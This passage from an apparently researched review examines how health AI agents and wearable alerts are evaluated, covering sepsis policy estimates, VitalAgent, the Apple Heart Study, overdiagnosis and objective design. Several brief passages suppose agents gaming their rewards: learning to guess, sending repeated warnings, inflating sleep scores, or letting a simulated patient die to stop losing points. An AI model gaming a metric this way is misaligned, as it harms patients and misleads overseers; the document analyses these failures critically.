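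Komorowski and colleagues then tested the AI Clinician's policy on records of about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. No patient in the study had been treated on its advice, so they could only estimate how well it would have done. It appeared to do better than the doctors, and death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues published critiques of this kind of evaluation in 2018 and 2019. One of their concerns was confounding, since doctors treat sicker patients more heavily. Suppose that of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 800 are mildly ill, get no vasopressor and have a 5% death rate. The other 200 are severely ill, all get the drug, and have a 40% death rate. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the treatment of only the 800 mild cases, so its estimated death rate is 5%, compared with 12% under the doctors'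 policy. In practice, most of the other 200 might die without the drug.

Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to severely ill patients who went untreated, but in this example there are none. Even when such patients exist, the correction works only if the records show how ill each patient was. A doctor may have withheld a drug because of something they saw at the bedside that nobody wrote down.

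Gottesman and colleagues also warned that such an evaluation may depend on very few patients. Suppose a new policy agrees with the doctors on 70% of decisions, independently each time, and three days of treatment involve 18 decisions. Only about 28 of 17,000 patients would have received the recommended treatment throughout. Two more deaths among those 28 would raise the policy's estimated death rate by seven percentage points. Common statistical methods also use partial matches, but they still tend to give most of the weight to a few patients.

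Testing a health agent on old wearable data would be even harder. If the agent made one recommendation a week for a year, with the same 70% agreement, a company would be unlikely to find one complete match among a million users.

### Google's Personal Health Agent

Language-model agents can answer questions about almost any kind of health data, so researchers usually test them on sets of tasks rather than in a simulated body. Heydari and colleagues built Google's Personal Health Agent, a research prototype with three specialized sub-agents, and evaluated it on ten tasks. Experts and users spent about 1,100 hours on the evaluation.

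| Ability | Test material | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 354 analysis plans and 173 code tests | Data scientists, software engineers and automatic scoring |
| Medical knowledge | 2,145 multiple-choice questions and 1,511 sets of symptoms | Automatic scoring |
| Personal answers | 50 medical questions | 17 users |
| Interpreting health data | 30 user profiles | 5 doctors |
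| Coaching | 31 conversations with each version | 31 users and 3 health coaches |
| The whole system | 50 user profiles | 20 users and 5 health coaches |

Heydari and colleagues report that each specialized sub-agent outperformed the system they compared it with. The evaluation covered an unusually wide range of skills, and the doctors could mark down advice they thought excessive. But none of the ten tasks had the stated goal of testing whether the agent would recommend nothing when no action was needed. The diagnosis task began with symptoms, whereas many wearable alerts go to people who feel well.

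The judges also assessed plans, answers and conversations, but not the outcomes for people who followed the advice. A clear plan for raising a sleep score could therefore earn high marks even if following it didn't improve anyone's sleep.

Another Google-led project shows how AI could multiply proxies for health. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that searches wearable data for new signs of disease. One feature it found, steps divided by resting heart rate, had a correlation of −0.37 with insulin resistance. Adding the new features to basic facts about each person explained only another 2 percentage points of the variation in insulin resistance.

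The 12 clinicians who reviewed the results broadly agreed with the system about which findings were valid, but gave lower ratings for added clinical value and for their own confidence in acting on them. Their caution seems right, since taking a beta blocker would also improve the ratio. The researchers present the findings as hypotheses and call for tests, which a health agent would skip if it adopted one of the findings as a target.

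### VitalAgent's answers

In *VitalAgent*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that comes closer to continuous monitoring. It combines the language model DeepSeek-V4 Flash with 29 software tools, many of which analyse heart signals. Their benchmark has 1,862 questions about recordings of heart rhythm, activity and stress.

On questions about the current moment, such as whether the wearer is in atrial fibrillation (AF), VitalAgent answered 86.0% correctly, compared with 54.5% for the best competing system. On questions about a longer period, such as how much of the past hour the wearer spent in AF, the scores were 55.7% and 30.0%. Picking tools at random reduced VitalAgent's scores to 70.1% and 34.2%. The competing systems had different tools and inputs, so comparing them with VitalAgent does not isolate the benefit of having a language model choose the tools.

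About 40% of VitalAgent's mistakes on questions about longer periods concerned stress, because it had no dedicated tool for judging stress over time. Every question in the benchmark has a definite answer taken from labels or measurements. An agent that reported it could not judge stress would therefore have scored no better than one that guessed wrongly, and an agent trained on such scores would learn to guess.

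### False alerts and missed episodes

VitalAgent can also send alerts without being asked. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 90 hours of ECG recordings from 69 people, which contained 47 episodes of AF. They compared four methods: simple rules about the timing of heartbeats, an AI model trained on ECGs, both together, and both together with a language model that judged each alert's urgency. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

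| System | Episodes with an alert, out of 47 | False alerts | False alerts per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat rules | 24 | 337 | 99 |
| ECG model | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| ECG model and rules | 12 | 278 | 81 |
| ECG model, rules and language model | 15 | 317 | 93 |

The ECG model alone sent by far the fewest false alerts, but someone who wore it all day would still have received about five. It correctly labelled 99.8% of the ten-second stretches with AF and 86.6% of those without it. It avoided many more false alerts by waiting for strong evidence in three stretches in a row before alerting, much like the rule of waiting for several positive checks.

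Adding the language model produced alerts for three more episodes but also 39 more false alerts, or 13 for each extra episode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it had "no clear net benefit" in this set-up. The model raised the urgency of problems the system had already detected, which triggered more messages, but it detected no additional atrial fibrillation.

The design made this result likely because the language model could make an alert more urgent but could not cancel one that the other software had triggered, so it had no way to reduce the number of false alerts. The experiment is a fair test of that arrangement, but it doesn't show whether a language model can recognize an alert that isn't worth sending.

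The scoring has a related flaw. The ECG model on its own sent no new alert for 35 of the 47 episodes, and the benchmark counts all 35 as missed alerts. In 21 of those cases, the model had recognized the AF but sent no new alert because an earlier one in the same recording was still open. The other 14 never met the requirement of three stretches in a row, and 11 episodes in the recordings were too short to meet it. An agent trained to reduce the number of missed alerts would learn to send the same person repeated warnings.

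A perfect score would also require an alert for every episode, even those shorter than 30 seconds, although ASSERT linked only episodes of more than 24 hours to a clearly higher risk of stroke. The benchmark penalizes alerts when the heart rhythm is normal, but not correct alerts that lead to needless tests or to a drug that does more harm than good.

### Unnecessary tests and missed care

Some benchmarks for medical language models come closer to measuring excess care. In 2024, Christopher Williams and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the notes from real emergency department visits and asked whether each patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. GPT-4 Turbo was 8 percentage points less accurate than a junior doctor, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 24 points less accurate. Both identified most of the patients who needed care but recommended it for too many who did not. These models are outdated,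 so the size of the error is weak evidence about current ones. The method can still measure excess care because many of the patients were correctly sent home without the test or drug in question.

An AI system can also spend less on tests when it is set up to watch their cost. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into a benchmark in which an AI model or a doctor could ask questions and order tests, each with a realistic cost. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 79% of the cases at an average cost of $7,850 each. When the researchers had the same model play a panel of doctors, one of whom watched the budget, it diagnosed 80% for about $2,400 each. Most of the original spending was evidently unnecessary for reaching a diagnosis.

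But all 304 patients had an unusual illness, so the benchmark could not measure how often a model would diagnose disease in a healthy person. An agent that recommended a scan for every patient would lose money on the scans but would never be wrong to suspect disease. If 5 of 1,000 smartwatch owners had the condition in question, recommending a scan for everyone would send 995 people for a scan they did not need.

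Penalizing only excess care would encourage agents to omit care that patients need. In a 2025 benchmark called NOHARM, David Wu and colleagues had experts judge the possible harm of more than 4,000 treatment and testing options in 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Of the 31 language models they tested, the worst gave severely harmful recommendations in about 22% of cases. Roughly three quarters of the errors across all models were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed.

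An agent trained only to order fewer tests could make those omissions more common. But the patients in NOHARM already had problems that worried a doctor, so a missed test could harm them more than it would harm most people who receive an alert from a watch.

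## Observations, surveys and case reports from device users

The harm from an agent's false alerts depends on how people react to them, so counting the alerts in a benchmark isn't enough to measure it. One wearer might ignore an alert that would lead another to go to an emergency department. Researchers have studied these reactions in people who already use the devices, but most of the studies have no comparison group. They can show what happened after an alert, but rarely whether the alert caused it.

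### The Apple Heart Study

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled 419,297 American Apple Watch owners who said they had never had atrial fibrillation (AF). The watch checked each wearer's pulse for one minute every two hours. After an irregular reading, it checked every 15 minutes, and it sent an alert once five of six readings were irregular. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a single continuous AF episode would have to last at least 75 minutes to trigger an alert.

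Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 participants (0.52%) got an alert. Stanford Medicine (2019), whose researchers ran the study with Apple's funding, saw this low figure as answering fears that the watch would alarm healthy people. The figure was low partly because the participants were young (average age 41). Among those aged 65 or over, 3.1% got an alert.

The study did not check the heart rhythm of most people who got an alert. To be checked, they first had to attend a video visit with a study doctor, and NEJM reports that 1,216 did not. According to Journal for Clinical Studies' *Apple heart study*, the researchers then mailed ECG patches to 658 people. Of these, 450 returned a patch with usable data, and 34% of those patches showed AF (97.5% confidence interval 29% to 39%).

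Some of the two thirds of alerts that the patch did not confirm may still have been correct, because AF often comes and goes and people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the alert. When the watch sent another alert while someone was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed AF 84% of the time. But people who get a second alert within a week probably have more frequent AF than most people who get a first one, so 84% may be too high for first alerts.

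The missing patches add far more uncertainty. Patches detected AF in about 153 people, or 7% of everyone who got an alert. If all 1,711 people without a usable patch also had AF, the share would be 86%.

Of the 1,376 people who had received an alert and answered a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. Stanford Medicine gives a figure of 76%, which includes contact with the study's own video service. Mintu Turakhia, a senior researcher on the study, took this as a sign that many people had actively sought care. It could equally reflect unnecessary care, since about 780 people contacted an outside provider, five times as many as had atrial fibrillation detected by a patch.

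A few participants probably benefited. The researchers urgently contacted 20 people, 18 of whom had atrial fibrillation with a heart rate above 200 beats a minute. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of them would soon have gone to hospital anyway.

At ESC (2026), the European Society of Cardiology's annual congress, a Stanford researcher presented an analysis of blood thinners prescribed after the study's alerts. Prescription data can show how often an alert leads to treatment, but not whether the treatment helped. Johnson and colleagues note that people with newly detected AF in the Apple study were 59 on average, and they expect that many had too low a stroke risk to benefit from blood thinners.

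### What people and doctors do after an alert

*Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026) followed people in Japan aged 60 or over who took drugs for high blood pressure. All used an Omron home blood pressure monitor that also records a 30-second ECG. The table compares them with participants in three studies of wearables, using figures from Kakei and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues, and *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*.

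| Study | Participants who got an alert | AF among those checked | Follow-up after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | 0.5% | 34% | 57% |
| Fitbit Heart Study | 1.0% | About a third | 35% |
| Huawei Heart Study | 0.2% | 87% | 62% |
| Omron Heart Study | 45% | 13% | 24% |

The studies checked for AF in different ways, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In the Apple and Fitbit studies, people wore a patch some time after the alert. In the Omron study, cardiologists reviewed the recordings that had caused the alerts, so the 13% more directly measures how often the device was right.

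The Omron device sent so many alerts largely because participants used it so often. They were supposed to record four ECGs a day for three months, or about 360 each. If errors were independent, one false alarm per 700 recordings would produce as many false positives as the study found.

Only 399 of the 1,700 people who got an alert visited a clinic or hospital because of it. The researchers did not tell people what the cardiologists had concluded, so they had only the device's message to base that decision on. People who felt no palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of going, which is a problem because screening is meant to find atrial fibrillation that people don't feel. Kakei and colleagues accept that ignoring an alert may have been reasonable, particularly for people who got only one.

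But many people who did have AF also went without care. A year after enrolment, 105 of the 220 people with confirmed AF had no diagnosis from their own doctor. The true number may be lower, since 44 of the 220 did not answer the final questionnaire. Only 28 people reported starting a blood thinner, whereas everyone with a confirmed diagnosis in EQUAL started one.

Some doctors readily act on wearable data. *Wearables in Wales* describes a 2022 survey of 25 hospital consultants, 11 of whom had diagnosed atrial fibrillation from a patient's wearable alone. Ten of those 11 then prescribed a blood thinner or changed the patient's drugs without further tests. This could be good practice if they had read a clear ECG, but not if they had only seen a pulse alert. The survey counted doctors rather than patients, so it can't show how often either happened.

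If every doctor ordered a follow-up test, other patients might have to wait longer. Johnson and colleagues assume that 0.8% of the world's 560 million smartwatch users get an alert and that each wears a patch for a week, which comes to 31 million days of ECG recordings. They expect these recordings to confirm 3.5 million cases of AF. If only a third of the patches showed AF, as in the Apple and Fitbit studies, the number would be about 1.5 million. They would rather use much of this ECG capacity for patients who have had a stroke, 15% to 24% of whom have AF. They also suggest that AI could read the recordings and staff could check only those in which it finds an important abnormality.

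### Alerts for high blood pressure

In September 2025 Apple introduced alerts for possible high blood pressure, based on 30 days of optical readings from the Apple Watch. The company expected to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year. In its validation study, the feature detected 41% of people with hypertension and sent no alert to 92% of those without it.

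Adam Bress and colleagues calculated in 2026 how a hypertension alert from a watch would change the chance that an American with no diagnosis has the condition. For someone under 30, an alert raises the chance from 14% to 47%. For someone aged 60 or over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 34%. About a third of the older users who never get an alert would therefore have high blood pressure, and some of them may skip a blood pressure check as a result.

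Yesil (2026) reports in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening* that a newer algorithm did better in a study of 196 people. The researchers compared it with 24-hour cuff monitoring, the standard test. The algorithm detected 65.8% of the people with hypertension, compared with 55.3% for a single check in a doctor's office. Each method gave a normal result to 90% of those without hypertension. These percentages imply that 76 people had hypertension, of whom the watch found 50 and the office check 42, and that each method gave 12 false positives.

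About 81% of the watch's positive results were correct, but nearly 40% of the participants had hypertension. If 100 out of 1,000 people had hypertension, the same algorithm would correctly alert 66, miss 34 and give 90 false alerts, so only 42% of its alerts would be correct.

Checking an alert for high blood pressure is easier than checking one for AF, because people can buy a cuff and use it for a week. Treatment for high blood pressure also has much better evidence, including the SPRINT trial. The main dangers are that someone starts a drug without this check, or that users with false alerts make large numbers of appointments. The accuracy studies did not follow people after their alerts, so they can't show how often either happens or how many strokes the alerts might prevent.

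### Anxiety about the heart

In 2020 the psychologist Lindsey Rosman and two colleagues described a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who recorded 916 ECGs on her smartwatch in a year. Most were normal, but the other results frightened her, and she made 12 visits to clinics and emergency departments. She eventually had psychological treatment for health anxiety.

*The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with no known illness who needed emergency care for a panic attack. He had chest pain and had misread his unremarkable smartwatch ECGs as signs of danger. Such cases show that a watch can be part of escalating worry, but not how common this is or whether the same people would have worried about something else without the watch.

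*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well‐Being* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with atrial fibrillation (AF) who used wearables with similar patients who did not. HealthDay's *Wearables Linked to Higher Specific, Informal Health Care Use in A-Fib* (2024) reports that 83 of the 172 patients used a wearable. Over nine months, the users had more AF-related care and relied more on informal care, such as calls and messages to clinics. One in five users, only about 17 people, reported feeling anxious about irregular-rhythm alerts and always contacting a doctor after one.

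UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety* presents the study as the first to show that wearables can "significantly amplify anxiety" in such patients. The design can't establish this, because the researchers matched users and non-users only on recorded characteristics, and people who already worry about their hearts are probably more likely to buy a watch.

The same problem affects *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, which drew on records of 16,320 patients with atrial fibrillation (AF). Over 90 days, wearable users received more health care than similar non-users, especially ablation, a procedure that destroys the heart tissue that triggers AF. Their pulse rates were no better. The wearables may have led to procedures, but patients with troublesome AF may also have bought a wearable while considering an ablation.

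In a Michigan study, *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers interviewed 76 people who had contacted them about alerts for an irregular heart rate. The alerts had made 26 of them mildly anxious and 6 moderately anxious. Only 5 of the 86 people in the full group had atrial fibrillation. Nearly all the alerts came from home blood pressure monitors rather than watches.

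Monitoring can also calm people. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients said that normal results made them feel safe and that abnormal ones worried them. The reassurance may contribute to the problem for someone like the woman with 916 ECGs, because each normal result relieves the worry only until the next symptom.

*Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* found that anxiety changed by similar amounts in smartwatch users who had and had not owned a smart device before. This suggests that doctors need not avoid giving watches to first-time users, but the finding does not compare having a watch with having none.

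### Sleep scores and false feedback

In 2017 Kelly Baron and colleagues coined the term orthosomnia for an unhealthy pursuit of perfect sleep data. They described three patients whose sleep trackers had become part of their sleep problem. After overnight brain recordings in a sleep laboratory showed that one woman had slept deeply, she asked why her Fitbit showed her sleeping poorly.

Some patients who use sleep trackers stay in bed longer to raise the hours recorded. This can make insomnia worse because they spend more time lying awake. Specialists treat insomnia partly by shortening the time in bed, so an agent rewarded for total sleep time could easily recommend an earlier bedtime to people who should go to bed later. Three patients from a sleep clinic are too few to show how often this happens, and people whose trackers helped them had no reason to go there.

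Experiments with false feedback provide stronger evidence that a score can affect people, because the researchers chose at random who got good news. In 2014 Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal told students that a test had measured how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep. They gave some students a figure of 28.7%, supposedly better than average, and others 16.2%. The numbers were invented, but students who got the higher one did better on tests of attention and mental speed. The students' own ratings of how well they had slept did not predict their results.

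Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2018 with 63 people who had insomnia. The participants wore a tracker and were given invented reports of a good or bad night. During the day, those given bad reports felt sleepier and less alert, and had a lower mood, than those given good ones.

These effects lasted for hours, and neither experiment tested whether months of bad scores damage sleep itself. But the experiments show that asking users how they feel is not an independent check on a sleep score they have already seen. A company that rewarded its agent for users' reported energy could train it to inflate their sleep scores. Those users might really feel better for a while, even if they had untreated sleep apnoea.

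### AI interpretation of personal data

Shortly after the launch of ChatGPT Health, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post gave it ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health, and it gave him an F. Fowler's doctor disagreed, and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that an insurer probably wouldn't pay for further testing. When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT Health's grades ranged from F to B, while Anthropic's Claude gave him a C.

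ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max and on heart rate variability, neither of which is a good basis for grading someone's heart. Fowler also noticed that resting heart rate had jumped with each new watch, which suggests that some of the trends came from the devices. One person's test can't measure how often the software is wrong, but it is good evidence of inconsistency because ChatGPT gave different answers from the same data.

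*ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, published by Tom's Guide in July 2026, reports a more basic error. Journalists are more likely to write about such mistakes than about sensible answers, and both products may have improved since these tests.

In November 2026, Boxall (2026) complained in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* that the new health features could do more harm than good. Boxall had worn devices from Google, Apple and Oura and took the data to several medical appointments, some in an emergency room. Doctors, nurses and paramedics all said that such devices were not very reliable. They did their own tests and found nothing wrong.

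Boxall credits the data with prompting a check-up but wonders whether years of tracking had drawn attention to changes that did not matter. Google does not offer its blood pressure trends for diagnosis, so users who get a warning still have to see a doctor, who may not find the underlying data useful. Boxall also cites a British poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had looked at wearable data without understanding it.

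### Rescue stories and possible overdiagnosis

In Health Tech World's *A second set of eyes* (2026), a physician describes a 52-year-old patient who was training for her first triathlon. Her wearable readings had stayed within the normal range for 14 months, but AI software detected that her resting heart rate was slowly rising and her heart rate variability was falling. The physician ordered thyroid tests, which showed subclinical hyperthyroidism, a condition in which thyroid-stimulating hormone is low but thyroid hormone levels are still normal.

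The physician presents this as a diagnosis made months before symptoms would have appeared. That may be right, since the condition can progress. It also raises the risk of AF and bone loss. But hormone levels often return to normal without treatment. Doctors are more inclined to treat older patients and those with very low levels. The drugs and radioactive iodine they use can have serious side effects. An ultrasound to look for the cause could also find a small thyroid cancer that would never have harmed her. Judging whether the alert helped would require knowing how low her hormone level was, whether a later test confirmed it, and what treatment she had.

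We would also need to know how many other patients the software had flagged. Suppose it flagged 500 people and all of them had thyroid tests. About 1% of adults have subclinical hyperthyroidism, so the tests would find around five cases even if the flags had nothing to do with the thyroid. Each could lead to a report like this one. The physician also writes about "our platform" and so has an interest in its success.

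The evidence of benefit is clearer when the disease is dangerous and treatable. MacDailyNews' *Apple Watch ECG saves triathlete's life* (2026) describes a triathlete named Connor whose heart rate reached about 219 beats a minute during a race. His watch's ECG indicated AF, and doctors then found a congenital heart defect and operated on it. He had already noticed his fitness declining, so he might have seen a doctor eventually, but the watch probably led to an earlier diagnosis.

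Connor's story comes from a 35-second video that Apple released. Companies choose customers with good stories, and people whose alerts led to nothing rarely have one. With 560 million smartwatches in use, even a benefit to one wearer in a million each year would give companies 560 stories to choose from. If one wearer in 10,000 had an unnecessary procedure, that would be 56,000 people, and most would never know it was unnecessary.

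When a watch alert leads to treatment for a harmless condition and the user stays well, the user may gratefully believe the watch saved them. Angela Raffle and Muir Gray call this the popularity paradox of screening, because more overdiagnosis produces more satisfied patients. User ratings and testimonials therefore can't show whether a health agent saves lives or mostly finds harmless disease.

Case series avoid some of this bias because doctors can confirm each diagnosis. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* documents children with confirmed heart rhythm disorders whose Apple Watches had contributed to the diagnosis. Some families had sought care mainly because of an alert. But the researchers worked at a large referral centre, which sees more children with real disorders than an ordinary clinic. They also could not calculate how many of the watches' alerts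 were false.

In interviews for *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, some patients said they used trackers to confirm their symptoms and manage their alcohol, caffeine or stress. Patients without symptoms valued learning about episodes they would otherwise have missed. The interviews show why people keep wearing the devices, but not whether changing their habits helped, because a patient who cuts down on coffee after a bad week would often have had a better week afterwards anyway.

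## Which objectives would avoid these failures

Designers choose a health agent's objective, though they can't control how people react to its alerts. Under the simplest objective, the agent takes whichever action it expects will most raise a single metric, such as a readiness score.

### Maximize a metric

This rule is easy to check, and feedback arrives within days. It also prevents neglect, since an agent that pursues lower blood pressure won't leave a patient on the same dose for months just because nobody has looked at the readings.

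But the rule offers no protection if the metric is a poor surrogate. An agent following it would have chosen encainide in CAST and the ventilator in SERVE-HF. Timmerman Report's *Wellness Tech* (2026) cites two academic reviews of consumer wearables that found slight increases in physical activity and mixed results for health.

A metric can also score very different dangers the same. Researchers often judge insulin dosing by time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) points out that an agent maximizes time in range if it earns a fixed reward inside the range and nothing outside it. Under that reward, a glucose of 65 mg/dL is as bad as one of 30, although a snack would fix a glucose of 65 and a glucose of 30 could be fatal.

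### Keep the metric in a range

Designers can instead penalize readings more heavily the further they stray, especially on the dangerous side. For glucose, one common penalty is the Magni risk function, which *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives as:

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Here g is glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 139, and a reading of 50 is as bad as one of 400. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this Magni formula with the Kovatchev formula, which penalizes low glucose less, so that 50 is only as bad as 250. The choice between these standard formulas therefore affects how much high glucose an agent should accept to avoid a low. Someone who lives alone and might not wake during a low could reasonably prefer the Magni formula.

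Small changes to the penalties can affect how well an agent controls glucose. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents in simulation under four schemes that differed only in how they penalized glucose readings outside the target range. Time in range varied from 75% to 93%. The scheme with the harshest penalties did worst, and the researchers had softened it to make training more stable.

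Very large penalties are still common for the worst outcomes. The agent in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) loses 15,000 points if predicted glucose drops to 39 or below, which makes it very cautious when glucose is falling. A large penalty also removes an incentive to let the patient die, which would end the simulation and stop the agent from losing more points. For example, an agent that loses half a point for every five minutes of high glucose loses 144 points over a full day, so it would lose less by letting the patient die early in the day if the penalty for death were only 100. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by making the penalty for an early end larger when more time remains.

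The same testbed gives the agent a small bonus when glucose is stable and the agent has not intervened. Wearable scores could include a similar bonus, since they otherwise give an agent no incentive to stop intervening.

A target range prevents overshooting, much as dose limits do in insulin pumps. In ACCORD, a minimum A1C would have ruled out the more dangerous target. But a range doesn't help if the metric is wrong. In CAST, many patients died with their extra heartbeats well under control. A range also does little about overdiagnosis, because it doesn't settle whether the agent should be measuring a healthy person at all.

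### Count patient outcomes and subtract the harms

An agent could also estimate what each action would do for the patient and choose the one with the highest value of:

expected benefit − harm from tests − harm from treatment − worry

All four terms need the same unit, such as days of healthy life. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent should leave people alone unless it expects to help them.

For an alert, this rule reduces to a threshold on p, the probability that the person has the condition. Alerting is worthwhile when p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × harm, where the benefit goes to people who have the condition and the harm to people who don't. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this model to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm). If the benefit is 10 and the harm is 1, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

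In the earlier example of a watch that checks 100,000 people, 31% of the alerts from a single check were correct. Acting on 100 of those alerts would bring 310 units of benefit and 69 of harm. Over 12 monthly checks, 4% of the people who got an alert had the condition. Acting on 100 of those people would bring 40 units of benefit and 96 of harm.

The person's history therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check. Someone whose first check is positive has a 31% chance of having the condition. If the first check is normal and the second is positive, the chance is only 4%, because the normal result had already made the condition very unlikely. A positive third check would then raise it to 80%, if the errors are independent. An agent that quoted the alert's average accuracy would be right only in the first of these cases.

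Patients can reasonably set different thresholds. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues add such preferences to their formula. Suppose a condition carries a 10% risk of stroke, and a drug prevents 30% of those strokes but causes serious bleeding in 0.6% of the people who take it. Someone who considers a serious bleed as bad as a stroke should take the drug if they have at least a 20% chance of having the condition. For someone who considers a bleed half as bad as a stroke, the threshold is 10%.

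### How overdiagnosis raises the threshold

The benefit of 10 assumes that everyone with the condition would eventually fall ill. If 40% never would, those people gain nothing from treatment and suffer at least the harm of 1 that a healthy person would. The average benefit of acting on a true case is then at most 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1, or 5.6.

| Share of true cases that are harmless | Average benefit of acting on a true case | Threshold for acting |
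|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9% |
| 40% | 5.6 | 15% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 95% | −0.45 | Never worth acting |

An alert that is right 31% of the time is no longer worth acting on once about 71% of true cases are harmless. An estimated 72% to 94% of papillary thyroid cancer cases in the United States were harmless.

Overdiagnosis probably harms a person more than a false positive does, because a second test usually corrects a false positive. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* lists fear, stigma and difficulty getting insurance among the harms of the diagnosis alone. Patients whose doctors only monitor the condition still have repeated tests, and many eventually have treatment.

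Vickers, Sud and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence*, use similar arithmetic for whole screening programs:

net benefit = deaths avoided − overdiagnoses ÷ w₁ − people screened ÷ w₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ are set so that one death from cancer is as bad as w₁ overdiagnoses, or as screening w₂ people. A blood test for prostate cancer prevents an estimated 10 deaths and causes an estimated 40 overdiagnoses per 1,000 men screened. With weights of 10 and 500, the net benefit is 10 − 40/10 − 1,000/500, equivalent to 4 deaths avoided. For lung scans, the estimated net benefit is −1.2 if everyone has one and +0.3 if only the tenth of people at highest risk do.

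The weights are a matter of opinion. If the burden of being screened counted five times as much, the prostate program would score −4.

Vickers and colleagues also found that the benefit of screening depends on which risk is used to select patients. Screening only the third of men most likely to develop prostate cancer lowers the net benefit from 4.0 to 3.4, because many of those cancers are harmless. Selecting men with a marker that predicts death better than it predicts diagnosis raises it to 5.6. A company could apply this by training its agent to predict strokes instead of AF diagnoses.

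The main weakness of this objective is that someone has to supply the estimates it uses. An agent that compares many actions will tend to pick those whose benefits it has overestimated. Before CAST, even a careful estimate might well have favoured encainide.

### Tests that change nothing

All the benefit in the threshold calculation comes from acting. If a doctor would do the same thing whatever the result, a test has no benefit, but the patient still bears the cost and the worry.

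*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), Wilson and Jungner's report for the World Health Organization, lists ten principles for screening, including an accepted treatment for the disease and an agreed policy on whom to treat. They considered treatment perhaps the most important criterion, and warned that alerting people can harm them if nobody has shown that earlier treatment helps. In one survey they discuss, a common cut-off for blood sugar would have labelled about 13% of adults in England and Wales diabetic, and nobody knew whether treating the mild cases helped.

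Before running a check, a health agent could list the possible results and what each would change. For a healthy 35-year-old, a correct atrial fibrillation alert would usually not lead to a blood thinner, because the guidelines don't recommend one when the risk of stroke is so low. The alert might still lead a doctor to look for another heart problem, but the agent would need evidence that this helps often enough to justify the check.

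*Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* found more than 50 later lists of screening criteria. Most overlapped with Wilson and Jungner's original list, which some critics consider too vague to apply consistently. RACGP's *Screening, case finding and prevention principles*, a guideline for Australian family doctors, is more specific in asking for evidence that screening improves survival or quality of life, or reduces illness.

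In their 1968 report, Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high rate of false positives in order to miss few cases. This makes sense for a test that people have once every few years, but this part of the report suits wearables badly. If a watch that checks daily misses a case today, it can catch it next week, and that delay is acceptable unless the condition is urgent.

### Stay close to established care

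Designers who don't trust their metric can let an agent pursue it while penalizing departures from existing care. The objective in *Correlated Proxies* is to maximize:

proxy score − λ × √χ²

The χ² term measures how much the agent changes the mix of situations patients end up in and the actions taken in them. λ equals σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the normal spread of the proxy under existing care and r is its correlation with the true objective. If the proxy were perfect, r would be 1 and there would be no penalty.

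Suppose patients under usual care spend 2% of their time with glucose above 300, and we treat the rest of their time as a single situation. A policy that raises this to 3% has a √χ² of 0.07, while one that raises it to 20% has a √χ² of 1.29, 18 times as much. If the correlation is 0.9, the second policy must improve the proxy by 0.56 standard deviations to offset the penalty. The researchers proved that if the improvement exceeds the penalty, the true objective has improved too. The proof assumes that the agent never creates a situation that doesn't occur under usual care.

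With this penalty, the simulated agent rewarded for saving money on insulin left the patient with about a third less health risk than the conventional dosing algorithm did. Penalizing only unusual doses left the risk slightly higher than with the conventional algorithm, even at the best setting, because small shortfalls still added up.

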